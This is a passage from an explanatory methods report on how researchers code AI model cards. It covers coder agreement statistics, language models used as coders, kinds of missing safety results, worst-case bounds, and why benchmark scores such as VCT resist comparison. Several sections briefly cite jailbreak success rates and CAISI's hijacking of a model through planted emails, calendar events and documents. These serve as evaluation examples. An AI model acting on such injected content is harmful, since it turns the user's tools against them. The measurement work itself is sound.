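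The analysts published their reasons for each grade, so readers can check the grading against the card. They did not publish how often the two independent coders agreed before the meetings, although STREAM asks developers for this statistic when people grade a test. All three analysts had helped write the standard, so even a high rate of agreement among them would not show that outsiders could apply it equally well. They acknowledge that reasonable observers might grade some items differently.

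The same card can look more or less detailed depending on the codebook. In its July comparison, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's biological and chemical testing of Claude Opus 4 a "High level of detail" rating and Google's testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro a "Moderate" one. Reed and colleagues also put Anthropic ahead of Google, but they found that the Claude Opus 4 card met fewer than half of the applicable STREAM criteria on every benchmark. The institute's November edition covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, but its entries can't be added to the STREAM counts because the two schemes measure different things. The counts of eight, eight and seven therefore describe only spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed.

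### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items to which two coders give the same value, can be high for a bad reason. If hardly any card contains a disclosure, two people who write "no" without reading will agree almost every time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa, that corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder had distributed their yeses and noes among the cards at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares two invented disclosures that two coders looked for in 100 cards.

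| | Common disclosure | Rare disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 40 | 90 |
| Only coder A says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Only coder B says yes | 10 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.29 |

For the common disclosure, each coder says yes to 50 cards. By chance, both would say yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no another 25%, so pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. For the rare disclosure, each coder says yes to only six cards, so pₑ is 0.06² + 0.94² = 0.8872 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. The coders agree more often on the rare disclosure, but nearly all of that agreement is shared noes that would be expected by chance. Of the ten cards that at least one coder marked yes, they agreed on two.

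Kappa can be low because a disclosure is rare, even if the coders were careful. Suppose two coders each notice 90% of real disclosures and wrongly record a disclosure in 5% of the cards that have none, and that their errors are independent. If half of the cards contain the disclosure, the coders agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% contain it, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.41, although the coders' error rates are the same.

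The low figure still reflects a real problem with the data. In the second case, each coder would report the disclosure in 9.25% of cards, almost twice the true 5%, because the false alarms slightly outnumber the real finds. Many of the safety disclosures that researchers most want to count are rare, so this error matters more for these disclosures than for, say, model names.

Kappa for a rare disclosure also depends on very few cards. If each coder in the table had changed a "no" to a "yes" on one of the eight disputed cards, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. Researchers should therefore report the four counts next to kappa for each item, rather than a single average for the whole codebook, which can hide low agreement on the hard items.

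Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, extends the idea to messier data. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the codes at random among the items. Alpha works with any number of coders, and it tolerates gaps, as when five people share the work and only two or three read each card. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. With STREAM's points as the scale and squared differences as the measure, a dispute between "satisfied" and "not satisfied" counts as 1 and a dispute between "satisfied" and "partially satisfied" counts as 0.25. Cohen's original kappa would treat the two disputes alike. Alpha does not remove the trouble with rare disclosures, however. For the two invented disclosures it comes to 0.60 and 0.29, the same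 as kappa to two decimal places.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and cards have no common layout that simple software could use. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and documents for five leading models, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, information about evaluation under 52, and licences under eight. Mamirov and colleagues therefore used language models, which can recognise a topic whatever its heading.

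Mamirov and colleagues' software codes one AI model on one topic at a time, such as jailbreaks. It writes search queries, collects passages from the web and gives them to three language models. Each language model labels the topic "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", and the software uses the majority label. Coding 50 AI models cost less than $3 in total. The researchers give the number of topics as 23, but their table lists 36. With either number, each label cost less than a tenth of a cent.

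The Atlas does not compare its labels with human ones. It reports validating the software on several kinds of models, which shows that the software runs on varied documents but not that its labels are right. It also does not name the three models or explain what happens when each picks a different label. All of the Atlas's company scores depend on these labels, whose accuracy is unknown.

The Atlas also measures something different from STREAM. Its software searches blog posts and code repositories as well as cards, so a topic can be rated "Detailed" even if the card omits it. "Absent" can mean that the developer disclosed nothing on the topic or that the search missed the relevant page.

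#### How accurate they are

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract risks from the 2,672 Hugging Face cards that had original text about them. It matched human coders on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. GPT-4o then sorted the risks into categories, matching human coders on 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Because that sample is small, the true rate for sorting could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also refined their instructions until the output matched human answers on a test sample, so agreement may be lower on new cards.

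GPT-4o did about equally well on a more independent test, matching 83% of the categories that other researchers had assigned by hand in a separate collection of risks. Yet when Rao and colleagues reviewed every label in their own catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. The gap is probably due to how they checked. Many risks fit more than one category, so a reviewer who sees the model's label may accept it even if they would have chosen a different one themselves. When the goal is to measure agreement, people should label the risks before seeing the model's answers.

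*OpenExtract* (2026), which describes a tool that collects data from health studies, reports kappa for 150 values from ten papers. It was 0.925 between two researchers. Between one of those researchers and three language models, it ranged from 0.51 for a small version of Qwen to 0.78 for a larger one. The researchers had discussed how to interpret the questions, and the instructions to the models did not fully capture what they had decided. Part of the researchers' high agreement therefore came from rules they had never written down, and a new hire with the same instructions might have done no better than the models.

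People do not always agree so well. *CroissantMiner* (2026) presents software that extracts descriptions of datasets, and uses a language model as a judge to grade each extracted value from 1 to 3. Two people graded 200 of the same values and agreed on 72.0%, and a third settled the other 56. The judge matched the resulting consensus on 71.5%, about as often as the two people matched each other. The kappas, 0.739 for the two people and 0.663 for the judge, look higher than they should. Cohen's plain kappa can't exceed raw agreement, so the 0.739 presumably comes from a version that gives partial credit for near misses. Reports of kappa should specify the version used.

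A wrong answer to an early question can also cause errors in several later ones. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) used three language models to answer four yes/no questions about research papers, the first being whether the paper was about generating text. People checked 110 papers. Most of the models' errors on two later questions came from papers that the people had ruled out at the first. Among papers where people and models gave the same first answer, agreement on those two questions was 92.5% and 96.2%. Similarly, a coder who wrongly decides that a model card reports a biological benchmark will go on to answer questions about the benchmark's graders, baseline and uncertainty.

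Most of these results come from models that have since been surpassed, and newer models will probably make fewer reading mistakes. But even those models can't use a passage that the search failed to retrieve, or follow a rule that nobody wrote down.

#### Why three models can share one error

If three models are each wrong on 10% of yes/no items, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8% of items (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* found that answers combined by voting matched people's answers better overall than any single model's did.

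But the errors are often not independent. In the Atlas, all three models read the same search results, so if the search misses a card's section on jailbreaks, all three will answer "Absent". Suppose that happens for 8% of items and the models err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong on 10.6% of items, slightly more often than a single model in the first calculation, and the vote is unanimous on the 8%. Models that learned from similar text may also misread the same phrase, and an ambiguous codebook can bias them all in the same direction. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on each risk and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some random variation, but not errors that the model makes every time.

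Figures in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) show the effect. On whether a paper builds on an existing disease model, two language models agreed with each other for 87.1% of papers but with the human answers for only 77.6% and 80.0%. If the question had just two possible answers and all three figures cover the same papers, both models disagreed with the human answer on about 14.8% of papers. If their disagreements with the human answers were independent, that share would be only about 4.5% (0.224 × 0.200). The paper suggests that this pattern may reflect mistakes in the human answers, which is possible, since several reviewers had compiled them. It could equally come from a misreading that the language models share. Someone has to reread the disputed papers to find out which explanation is right.

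The same doubt applies when one language model checks another. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a jury of language models found no factual errors in 26 of 48 cards that a language model had written. Some of those 26 may contain errors that the writing model and the jury both missed.

Human checks therefore have to include a random sample of the items on which the models were unanimous. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a database of 1,196 models whose details a language model extracted from papers. People reviewed the 72 that Epoch AI classed as notable, for reasons such as many citations or a prominent research group. Their review improves the entries readers are most likely to look up, but well-known papers may be easier to code than obscure ones, so the error rate in those 72 may be a poor guide to the rate in the other 1,124.

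A small random check can be useful. If people code 100 randomly chosen unanimous items without seeing the models' answers and find no errors, the true error rate among such items is probably below about 3%. Rare disclosures need a separate sample, because 100 random items may include only two or three of them. Instructions to the model can also prevent some errors. *CroissantMiner* told its model not to fill gaps from background knowledge and to return an empty value when the source did not state the answer. Researchers can also require the model to quote the exact sentence behind every "yes" and use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation appears in their saved copy of the card. This catches invented quotations but not disclosures that the model overlooked, so people also need to reread some of the cards it coded "no".

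## What a missing value means

When a model card gives no result for a test, the company may have skipped the test, run it and kept the score private, or published the score on another page. All three leave the same empty cell in a spreadsheet. Researchers often can't find out which happened, but they can record what evidence they have and work out how much the empty cells could change their conclusions.

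### Six kinds of silence

The table gives each kind of silence its own code, along with the evidence a coder needs before using it.

| Code | Evidence the coder needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | The developer says that it did not run the test | A developer writes that it ran no biological tests on its smallest model |
| Tested, unpublished | The developer mentions the test but gives no result | OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.6 Luna matched its predecessor on prompt injection, but printed no figure |
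| Published elsewhere | The result is in another public document | A developer leaves a jailbreak score out of the card but gives it in a blog post |
| Withheld for security | The developer says that the details would help attackers | A developer shows its biological test questions only to an independent body |
| Not applicable | This kind of model can't take the test | A test that uses images, for a model that reads only text |
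| Missed by the coder | A second reader finds the disclosure in the saved copy | A coder searches for "jailbreak" and skips a section called "adversarial robustness" |

Many blanks fit none of these descriptions. If a card never mentions a test, coders can't tell from it whether anyone ran the test, so they need a seventh code, "no information found", and should use it by default. Coders don't notice when they overlook a disclosure, so they can assign "missed by the coder" only after someone rereads the card. If second readers find a disclosure in 5% of the blanks they check, about 5% of the unchecked blanks are probably errors too.

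When CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it noted that Z.ai had not reported any agent security results. CAISI then gave its own measurements of how often the best of 31 public attacks could hijack the model through an email, a calendar event or a document. A dataset should record CAISI's measurements in a third-party cell and mark the first-party cell "no information found", because Z.ai may have run such tests without reporting them. Copying the measurements into the first-party cell would wrongly indicate that Z.ai had reported them.

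Counting information published outside the card can nearly double a result. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They found that 106 (21.2%) came with an acceptable use policy, in which the developer prohibits certain uses. They did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up another 19.2% of the sample, so if Alibaba's policy covers them all, 40.4% of the models have a policy. The lower figure is the right one for measuring what a user would learn from the card, and the higher one for measuring what developers have published. If a dataset codes policies like Alibaba's as "published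 elsewhere", readers can compute both figures.

### When every blank becomes "no" or zero

Suppose a researcher collects jailbreak results for ten models, measured as the share of attacks that succeed. Four cards report rates of 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%. A fifth developer says it did not run the test, and a sixth says it did but gives no figure. A seventh published a rate of 10% in a blog post. The eighth model only transcribes speech, so the test doesn't apply, and the last two cards don't mention jailbreaks.

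If every blank is coded as "no", four of the ten models (40%) seem to have had the test. If different kinds of blank get separate codes, the speech model is excluded and at least six of the remaining nine had the test. The two models whose cards don't mention the test may also have had it, which would make eight, so the true share is between 67% and 89%.

Entering zeros for missing values distorts the average more. The five published rates average 10%, but if the researcher uses only the cards and enters zero for every blank, the average falls to 4%. The industry then looks safer whenever another company stops publishing. If the researcher had instead recorded the share of attacks that each model resisted, the same zeros would have cut the average from 90% to 36% and made the models look much less safe.

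A missing value can reasonably be coded as zero on a scale that measures reporting, but averages on such a scale are hard to interpret. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as *Evaluation Cards*, scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models. It covered seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report got 0 on a topic if it gave no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without much method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. The study also scored 183 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders.

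Developers' own reports averaged 0.72 and third-party evaluations 2.62. An average of 0.72 could mean that 24% of the entries were excellent and the rest silent, or that 72% were vague and the rest silent. These would be very different industries. (The study's quarterly figures imply an even lower average, about 0.55, for reports issued at release. The 0.72 may include evaluations that developers published later.)

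Part of the gap between 0.72 and 2.62 also comes from how the reports entered the dataset. A developer's report is included because the company released a model, and it scores zero on every topic it omits, whereas an outside study is included because it evaluated one of the topics, so it can hardly score zero on that topic. A fairer comparison would score each developer only on the topics it chose to report. Developers might still score lower, since few of their reports reached the top score in any category, but the gap would probably be less than 1.9 points.

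### Three reasons for missing data

How much harm a blank does depends on why it is there. Statisticians use a classification that goes back to work by Donald Rubin in 1976. Let *Y* be a test result, *X* everything the dataset records about every model (its developer, size and release date, say), and *R* a marker that equals 1 if the result is public and 0 if it is missing. The three cases are:

- missing completely at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)
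- missing at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)
- missing not at random: P(R = 1 | X, Y) depends on *Y* even after accounting for *X*

Values are **missing completely at random** if, for example, a network fault stops a researcher's script from saving one card in twenty. The lost cards are no different from the others on average, so an average taken from the saved cards is less precise but still about right.

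Results are **missing at random** when the gaps follow a pattern that the recorded data fully explain, so the name is misleading. Suppose developers publish more about flagships than about cheaper models, as OpenAI did with its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that only a model's tier affects whether its result appears. Ten flagships have an attack success rate of 5%, and ten cheaper models have a rate of 15%. Developers publish results for eight of the flagships and two of the cheaper models. The published results average 7%, but the true average is 10%. A researcher who averages each tier separately and then weights the two tiers equally gets the correct 10%.

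This repair needs some published results in every group. Reuel and colleagues gave zero for environmental reporting to all four Gemini releases they scored, but gave 1 or 2 to three of the four releases of Gemma, Google's open-weight line. A researcher can therefore use the product line to predict where the gaps are, but has no Gemini figure from which to estimate the missing ones. Gemma's figures would be a doubtful substitute, since Gemma models are much smaller.

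Rates are missing not at random when a lab's decision to publish a rate depends on the rate itself. For example, five labs might run the same jailbreak test and get attack success rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 12% and 26%, which average 10%. If each lab publishes its rate only when it is below 10%, the public sees only 2%, 4% and 6%, which average 4%. Nothing else in the dataset distinguishes the labs that published from those that didn't.

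Selective reporting falls into this category by definition, because it means publishing some results and not others for reasons connected with the results. Ordinary imputation, which fills the blanks with estimates based on the published values, makes the problem worse. Filling both blanks with the published average of 4% leaves the average at 4%, which is still wrong, but lowers the standard error (a measure of how uncertain the average is) from 1.2 percentage points to 0.6. The estimate then appears almost twice as precise, even though the researcher has no new information.

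Multiple imputation is a better method. It fills each blank many times with different plausible values, so that the final uncertainty includes the uncertainty about what is missing. In its usual form, however, it bases those values on the published results. If three published results fall between 2% and 6%, it will rarely fill a blank with 26%. There are models for data missing not at random, but the researcher has to specify how strongly a bad result discourages publication, which can't be estimated from the published results.

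The published rates can't show which of the three cases applies. The public would also see rates of 2%, 4% and 6% if all five labs had rates near 4% and two forgot to publish. Distinguishing between these cases requires evidence from outside the cards. The psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues had such evidence for antidepressants in 2008, because drug companies had registered 74 trials with the US Food and Drug Administration before running them. The regulator judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and journals reported only three of them that way. Someone who read only the journals would have concluded that nearly every trial had succeeded. AI companies have no comparable register of safety tests, so nobody can make this comparison for model cards.

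### What predicts silence

The closest we can get to knowing why a value is missing is to ask developers. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed people involved in building or evaluating models at companies and non-profits. One company interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said that firms often run these evaluations only when they help to sell the product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Others gave more innocent reasons. They lacked research staff, had no good method for measuring some harms, or rented computers from providers that would not reveal their data centres' locations, which makes emissions hard to calculate.

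A blank under "environmental costs" could mean that the developer kept a bad figure private, never ran the test or couldn't measure the quantity. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they are good evidence that selective reporting happens, but not of how common it is.

The scores do show that environmental reporting became less common. Its average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Because the scale has only four values, these averages give a rough count of the models with any reporting. The four earlier models scored nine points in total, so at least three had some. At least nine of the eleven later models had none, since the group scored only two points. The average fell mostly because fewer developers reported anything, though the mix of developers may also have changed.

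Individual developers' reporting changed in different directions. Meta got the top score for bias reporting on OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, but 0 on Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 on Llama 4. It got the top score for environmental reporting on all six models. A researcher who tracked only Meta's overall openness would miss this difference, so any adjustment for missing results has to treat each topic separately.

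Who made the model is a strong clue to what a missing value means. Across all seven topics, Meta averaged 1.18 and Google 1.17, while AI21 Labs and Z.ai averaged 0.29. Averages differed less by type of organisation, with 0.77 for academia, 0.56 for non-profits, 0.55 for industry and 0.36 for government bodies.

Chae and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 500 open-weight models. They searched the cards for safety-related words, using a list of risks from the US standards agency NIST. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of these words, while cards for Qwen models contained few. When they grouped the cards by how similar their text was, several groups matched particular developers. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words a card contained, so developers of heavily used models apparently feel little pressure to write more.

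That result is evidence about what developers mention, not what they test, because a word count can't distinguish a test result from a disclaimer such as "may generate harmful content". The sample is also limited to very popular models, 75.2% of which had fields specifically about safety. Only 14% of the much larger set of Hugging Face cards that Rao and colleagues studied had a risk section. The two studies looked for different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that popularity matters across the whole site, even if it doesn't within the top 500.

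The grouping by developer also means that 500 cards reflect far fewer than 500 independent decisions. If Alibaba uses one template for its 96 Qwen models, a single choice by its staff determines whether 96 cells are filled or blank. A researcher who treats them as 96 separate choices will be much too confident about what predicts missing values.

A developer can publish more than its rivals and still leave out its own worst results, and comparing developers can't rule that out. The gaps would be missing at random if developer identity, which the dataset records, fully explained them. For a developer that publishes nothing, there is again no figure to work from.

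Third-party evaluations fill some of these gaps, but outsiders test popular developers' models more often. Reuel and colleagues counted 263 third-party evaluations of how OpenAI's models handle sensitive content and none for AI21 Labs. For less popular developers, a value missing from first-party reports is often missing from third-party evaluations too.

### 31 published results out of 857 releases

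Researchers can calculate how much a missing value could matter even when they can't explain why it is missing. In October 2026, Reuters reported on a count by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relayed the story, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

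SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 releases (3.6%). Only nine releases (1.1%) had such a result by launch day, and the other 22 got one later. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The reviewers found a published result for 3.6% of releases. Any results they overlooked would change this share little. If they missed one published result in ten, the true number would be about 34, or 4.0%.

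The share that companies tested is another matter. China Economic Review notes that they could have run tests privately. If *t* is the number of releases that they tested without publishing a matched result, the share tested is

(31 + t) / 857,

and *t* can be anything from 0 to 826. The share tested therefore lies between 3.6% and 100%. If all 13 of the intermediate cases involved real tests, the lower end rises to 5.1%, which hardly helps. The figure also says nothing about whether Chinese companies publish less than American ones, because that comparison would need a count of American releases by the same rules.

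Requiring each result to be matched to a model excludes some tests that did take place. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes tests by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025, CAICT reported on 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, but anonymised most of the results. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack, a result that a dataset can't assign to any model.

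Totals that don't name the models still allow some conclusions. If we know only how many models each company had in the test and that two of the 15 were high-risk, the high-risk share must be between 0% and 22% for Qwen, between 0% and 50% for Zhipu and between 0% and 100% for DeepSeek. If none of the 15 models is among SemiAnalysis's 31, the minimum share of releases that somebody tested also rises to 46 of 857, or 5.4%.

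A small amount of private information would help much more. Suppose an auditor with access to company records picked 100 of the 826 unmatched releases at random and found that the companies had tested 40 of them. The estimated share tested would be (31 + 0.40 × 826) / 857, or about 42%, with a range of roughly 33% to 52% due to sampling error. The interval would shrink from 96 points to 19 without any change in what the companies publish.

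### Bounds for an average

The same reasoning works for test scores. The economist Charles Manski developed it into a general method, often called worst-case bounds. The analyst first works out what the data imply without any assumption about the missing values, then adds assumptions one at a time.

Suppose three labs report attack success rates of 4%, 6% and 11%, and two labs are silent. The published rates average 7%. Each silent lab's rate must be somewhere between 0% and 100%, so the average for all five is at least

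(4 + 6 + 11 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 4.2%

and at most

(4 + 6 + 11 + 100 + 100) / 5 = 44.2%.

A researcher who enters zero for the labs that report no value gets the lower figure. Coding blanks as zero therefore means assuming that each of those labs has a perfect model.

In general, if a fraction *p* of the labs publish, their average is *m*, and scores can run from *L* to *U*, the overall average lies between

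p × m + (1 − p) × L and p × m + (1 − p) × U.

The distance between the two bounds is (1 − p)(U − L), here 0.4 × 100 = 40 points. It depends only on the share of labs that don't publish and the range of the scale, so more precise testing by the three labs that do publish would not narrow it.

Assumptions can narrow it, provided that the researcher can defend them.

| Assumption about the two silent labs | Average for all five |
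|---|---|
| None | 4.2% to 44.2% |
| Neither has a lower rate than the worst published one (11%) | 8.6% to 44.2% |
| Neither has a rate above 30% | 4.2% to 16.2% |
| Both rates are between 11% and 30% | 8.6% to 16.2% |
| Their rates average the same as the published ones | 7% |

The assumption that the two labs with missing values do worse is plausible if both used to publish this rate and stopped. It is much weaker if they may never have run the test, since they would then have no bad result to hide. A limit of 30% needs outside evidence, such as a third party running the same attacks on both labs' models and finding that fewer than 30% succeeded, with some margin for chance. The last row gives a single number because its assumption removes all uncertainty about the missing values. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

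Some questions have narrow answers even without assumptions about the missing rates. The median of the five rates (the middle one when they are in order) must be between 4% and 11%. It is 4% if the two labs that published no rate both have very low rates, and 11% if both have very high ones. At least two and at most four of the five labs have rates below 10%. The worst rate, which matters to people who worry about the most dangerous model, is the most uncertain of these figures because it is at least 11% but could be 100%.

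These bounds hold if the three published rates are exact and measure the same thing. Accounting for sampling error and differences in test conditions would widen them.

### Why funnel plots don't work for a handful of labs

Medical researchers often look for selective reporting with a funnel plot, which would be a natural method to try on model cards. Each study is a dot, placed horizontally by its result and vertically by its precision, so large studies are near the top and small ones near the bottom. If every study measures the same quantity and all of them are public, the large studies cluster near the true value and the small ones scatter evenly to both sides, forming an upside-down funnel. When small studies with unwelcome results are not published, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

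A funnel plot with one result from each of five labs has five points. If three of them come from small tests, there is a 25% chance (2 × 0.5³) that all three fall on the same side of the true value by luck. Meta-analysts usually want at least ten studies before they test a funnel plot for asymmetry, and even then the test often misses selective reporting.

Collecting more cards would not solve the deeper problems. A funnel plot assumes that the dots are repeated measurements of one quantity, or at least of similar ones, but each lab tests its own model, and the models differ. If the labs all use the same 200 attacks, the dots will also be at nearly the same height, so they won't form a funnel.

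The remaining differences in height are partly an artefact, because the standard error depends on the success rate itself. For a success rate *r* over *n* attacks, it is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 200 attacks, that is 1.0 percentage point for a rate of 2% and 2.8 points for a rate of 20%. Safer models therefore appear higher in the plot than less safe ones, which makes the plot asymmetric even if every lab publishes all its results.

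Funnel plots help detect small studies that are missing because their results were weak or due to chance. An AI company with something to hide is more likely to have a large, precise test with a bad result, and omitting that test leaves no gap at the bottom of the funnel, where small studies appear.

A more useful check is to compare each card with the same developer's previous one. Researchers list every test in the earlier card, mark whether it reappears, and record the reason for any omission. If OpenAI says it dropped a test because scores were close to the maximum, for example, researchers can check that explanation against its earlier cards. A test that disappears without explanation after a poor score is better evidence of selective reporting than a plot of five labs. Until developers state in a standard field why they left a result out, this check will miss tests that never appeared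 in any card.

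## When two reported numbers measure different things

Suppose one card reports that model A solved 70% of a set of tasks, and another reports that model B solved 60%. The ten-point gap is a difference between the models only if everything else was the same: the questions, the grading and the test conditions. Let *S*(A, *c*) be model A's score when someone tests it in setup *c*. The gap between the two cards then has two parts:

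S(A, c₁) − S(B, c₂) = [S(A, c₁) − S(B, c₁)] + [S(B, c₁) − S(B, c₂)].

The first bracket compares the two models in one setup. The second compares model B with itself in two setups, and readers can calculate it only if someone has tested B in both. The scores are comparable if the second bracket is small next to the gap. Even then, the result holds only for the setup *c*₁, because A could beat B with tools and lose to it without them.

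### How much the setup can change a score

A model's score on a benchmark can change greatly when the questions change. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 100%. noze's review, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, repeats OpenAI's results table but also gives a score of 39% on ExploitBench items from June to August 2026.

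The number of attempts a model gets also affects its score. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. Similarly, the success rate of attacks on a model depends on how many messages the attacker can send. In Cisco's tests, single-message attacks succeeded 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4, compared with 24.68% for attacks spread over a conversation. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the rates were 18.10% and 73.35%.

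Developers also choose the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, but R&D World reports that this run used an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls. The prompt can also affect scores. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

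Token limits are hard to compare because testers count tokens differently. CAISI allowed 500,000 "weighted" tokens on one programming test, counting tokens the model wrote at full weight and tokens it read at a discount. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots scores against the amount of reasoning instead of choosing a single limit. Anyone who takes a score from that curve has to record which point it came from, or the dataset may end up comparing one model's maximum effort with another's medium effort.

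Safeguards lower a capability score when they make the model refuse questions it could have answered. CAISI therefore switched off the outer filters on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for its capability tests and switched them on for its safeguard tests. As a result, "GPT-5.5" refers to two different systems in the same document. Some companies have not defined the version they tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, criticised Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly explaining the term.

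Graders can define success differently. A jailbroken model may agree to a harmful request and then give a useless answer, so CAISI measures both how often the model complies and how much relevant detail it gives. On malicious hacking requests, the best jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, which a grader checking only for compliance would miss.

Outsiders can't check any of these points for a private test unless its owner describes them. The advantage of private questions is that developers are less likely to have trained on them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the public benchmarks overstated GLM-5.2's ability, although readers have to trust CAISI's questions without seeing them.

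### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well models can find out what went wrong in laboratory experiments with viruses. It comes from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, and has 322 questions, many with images. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

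Reed and colleagues explain that OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio's recommended version, published after OpenAI's card, asks the model to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The harder format could reveal a difference that the easier one hides. Suppose each question lists five statements and the model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly gets all five right on 35% of questions (0.81⁵), while one that judges 85% correctly gets all five right on 44%. A four-point difference per statement becomes a nine-point difference per question. In the single-answer version, a model can answer correctly by recognising one correct statement, even if it would have misjudged the other four. A random guess also has a 20% chance of being right, compared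 with about 3% when the model has to pick the right combination.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer score higher on it. That is possible, although 59% is a low score for a test to saturate at unless many of its questions are flawed. Chance may also have contributed. With about 320 questions, the difference between two scores near 59% has a margin of error of seven or eight points, so a tie is compatible with a real gain of several points. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. The answer format is the most likely explanation for most of the discrepancy, but confirming this would require running both formats on the same questions.

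Google used the early questions too. Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards, its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, so readers couldn't compare the score with a virologist's. Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's chart of six biology and chemistry tests. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. But on the virology test, as Reed and colleagues point out, the experts had answered the harder format and Gemini the easier one, so the comparison favors Gemini.

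#### The same problem in 2026

VCT has since become one of the most widely used tests of its kind. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* chose it for tracking progress because Anthropic had described it as shared across the major labs. But companies may still report a shared test inconsistently. In May 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant listed a test called "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, used the heading "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". Matching by name would count these as two tests even if they are the same one.

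SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives Astra a score of about 61% on VCT. A dataset that took o3's score from OpenAI's card and Astra's from SecureBio would show almost no progress in nineteen months, from 59% to 61%. SecureBio's own score for o3 is 44%, which makes the rise 17 points.

Even those two scores may not be exactly comparable, because SecureBio left refused questions out of the 2026 figure. Ignoring refusals makes sense for measuring what a model knows, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how much help a user would get. If a model refused 30% of the questions and answered 61% of the others correctly, its score with refusals counted as wrong would be 43%, about the same as o3's in 2025. Researchers need the refusal rate to convert one kind of score into the other.

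### Risk levels have no common scale

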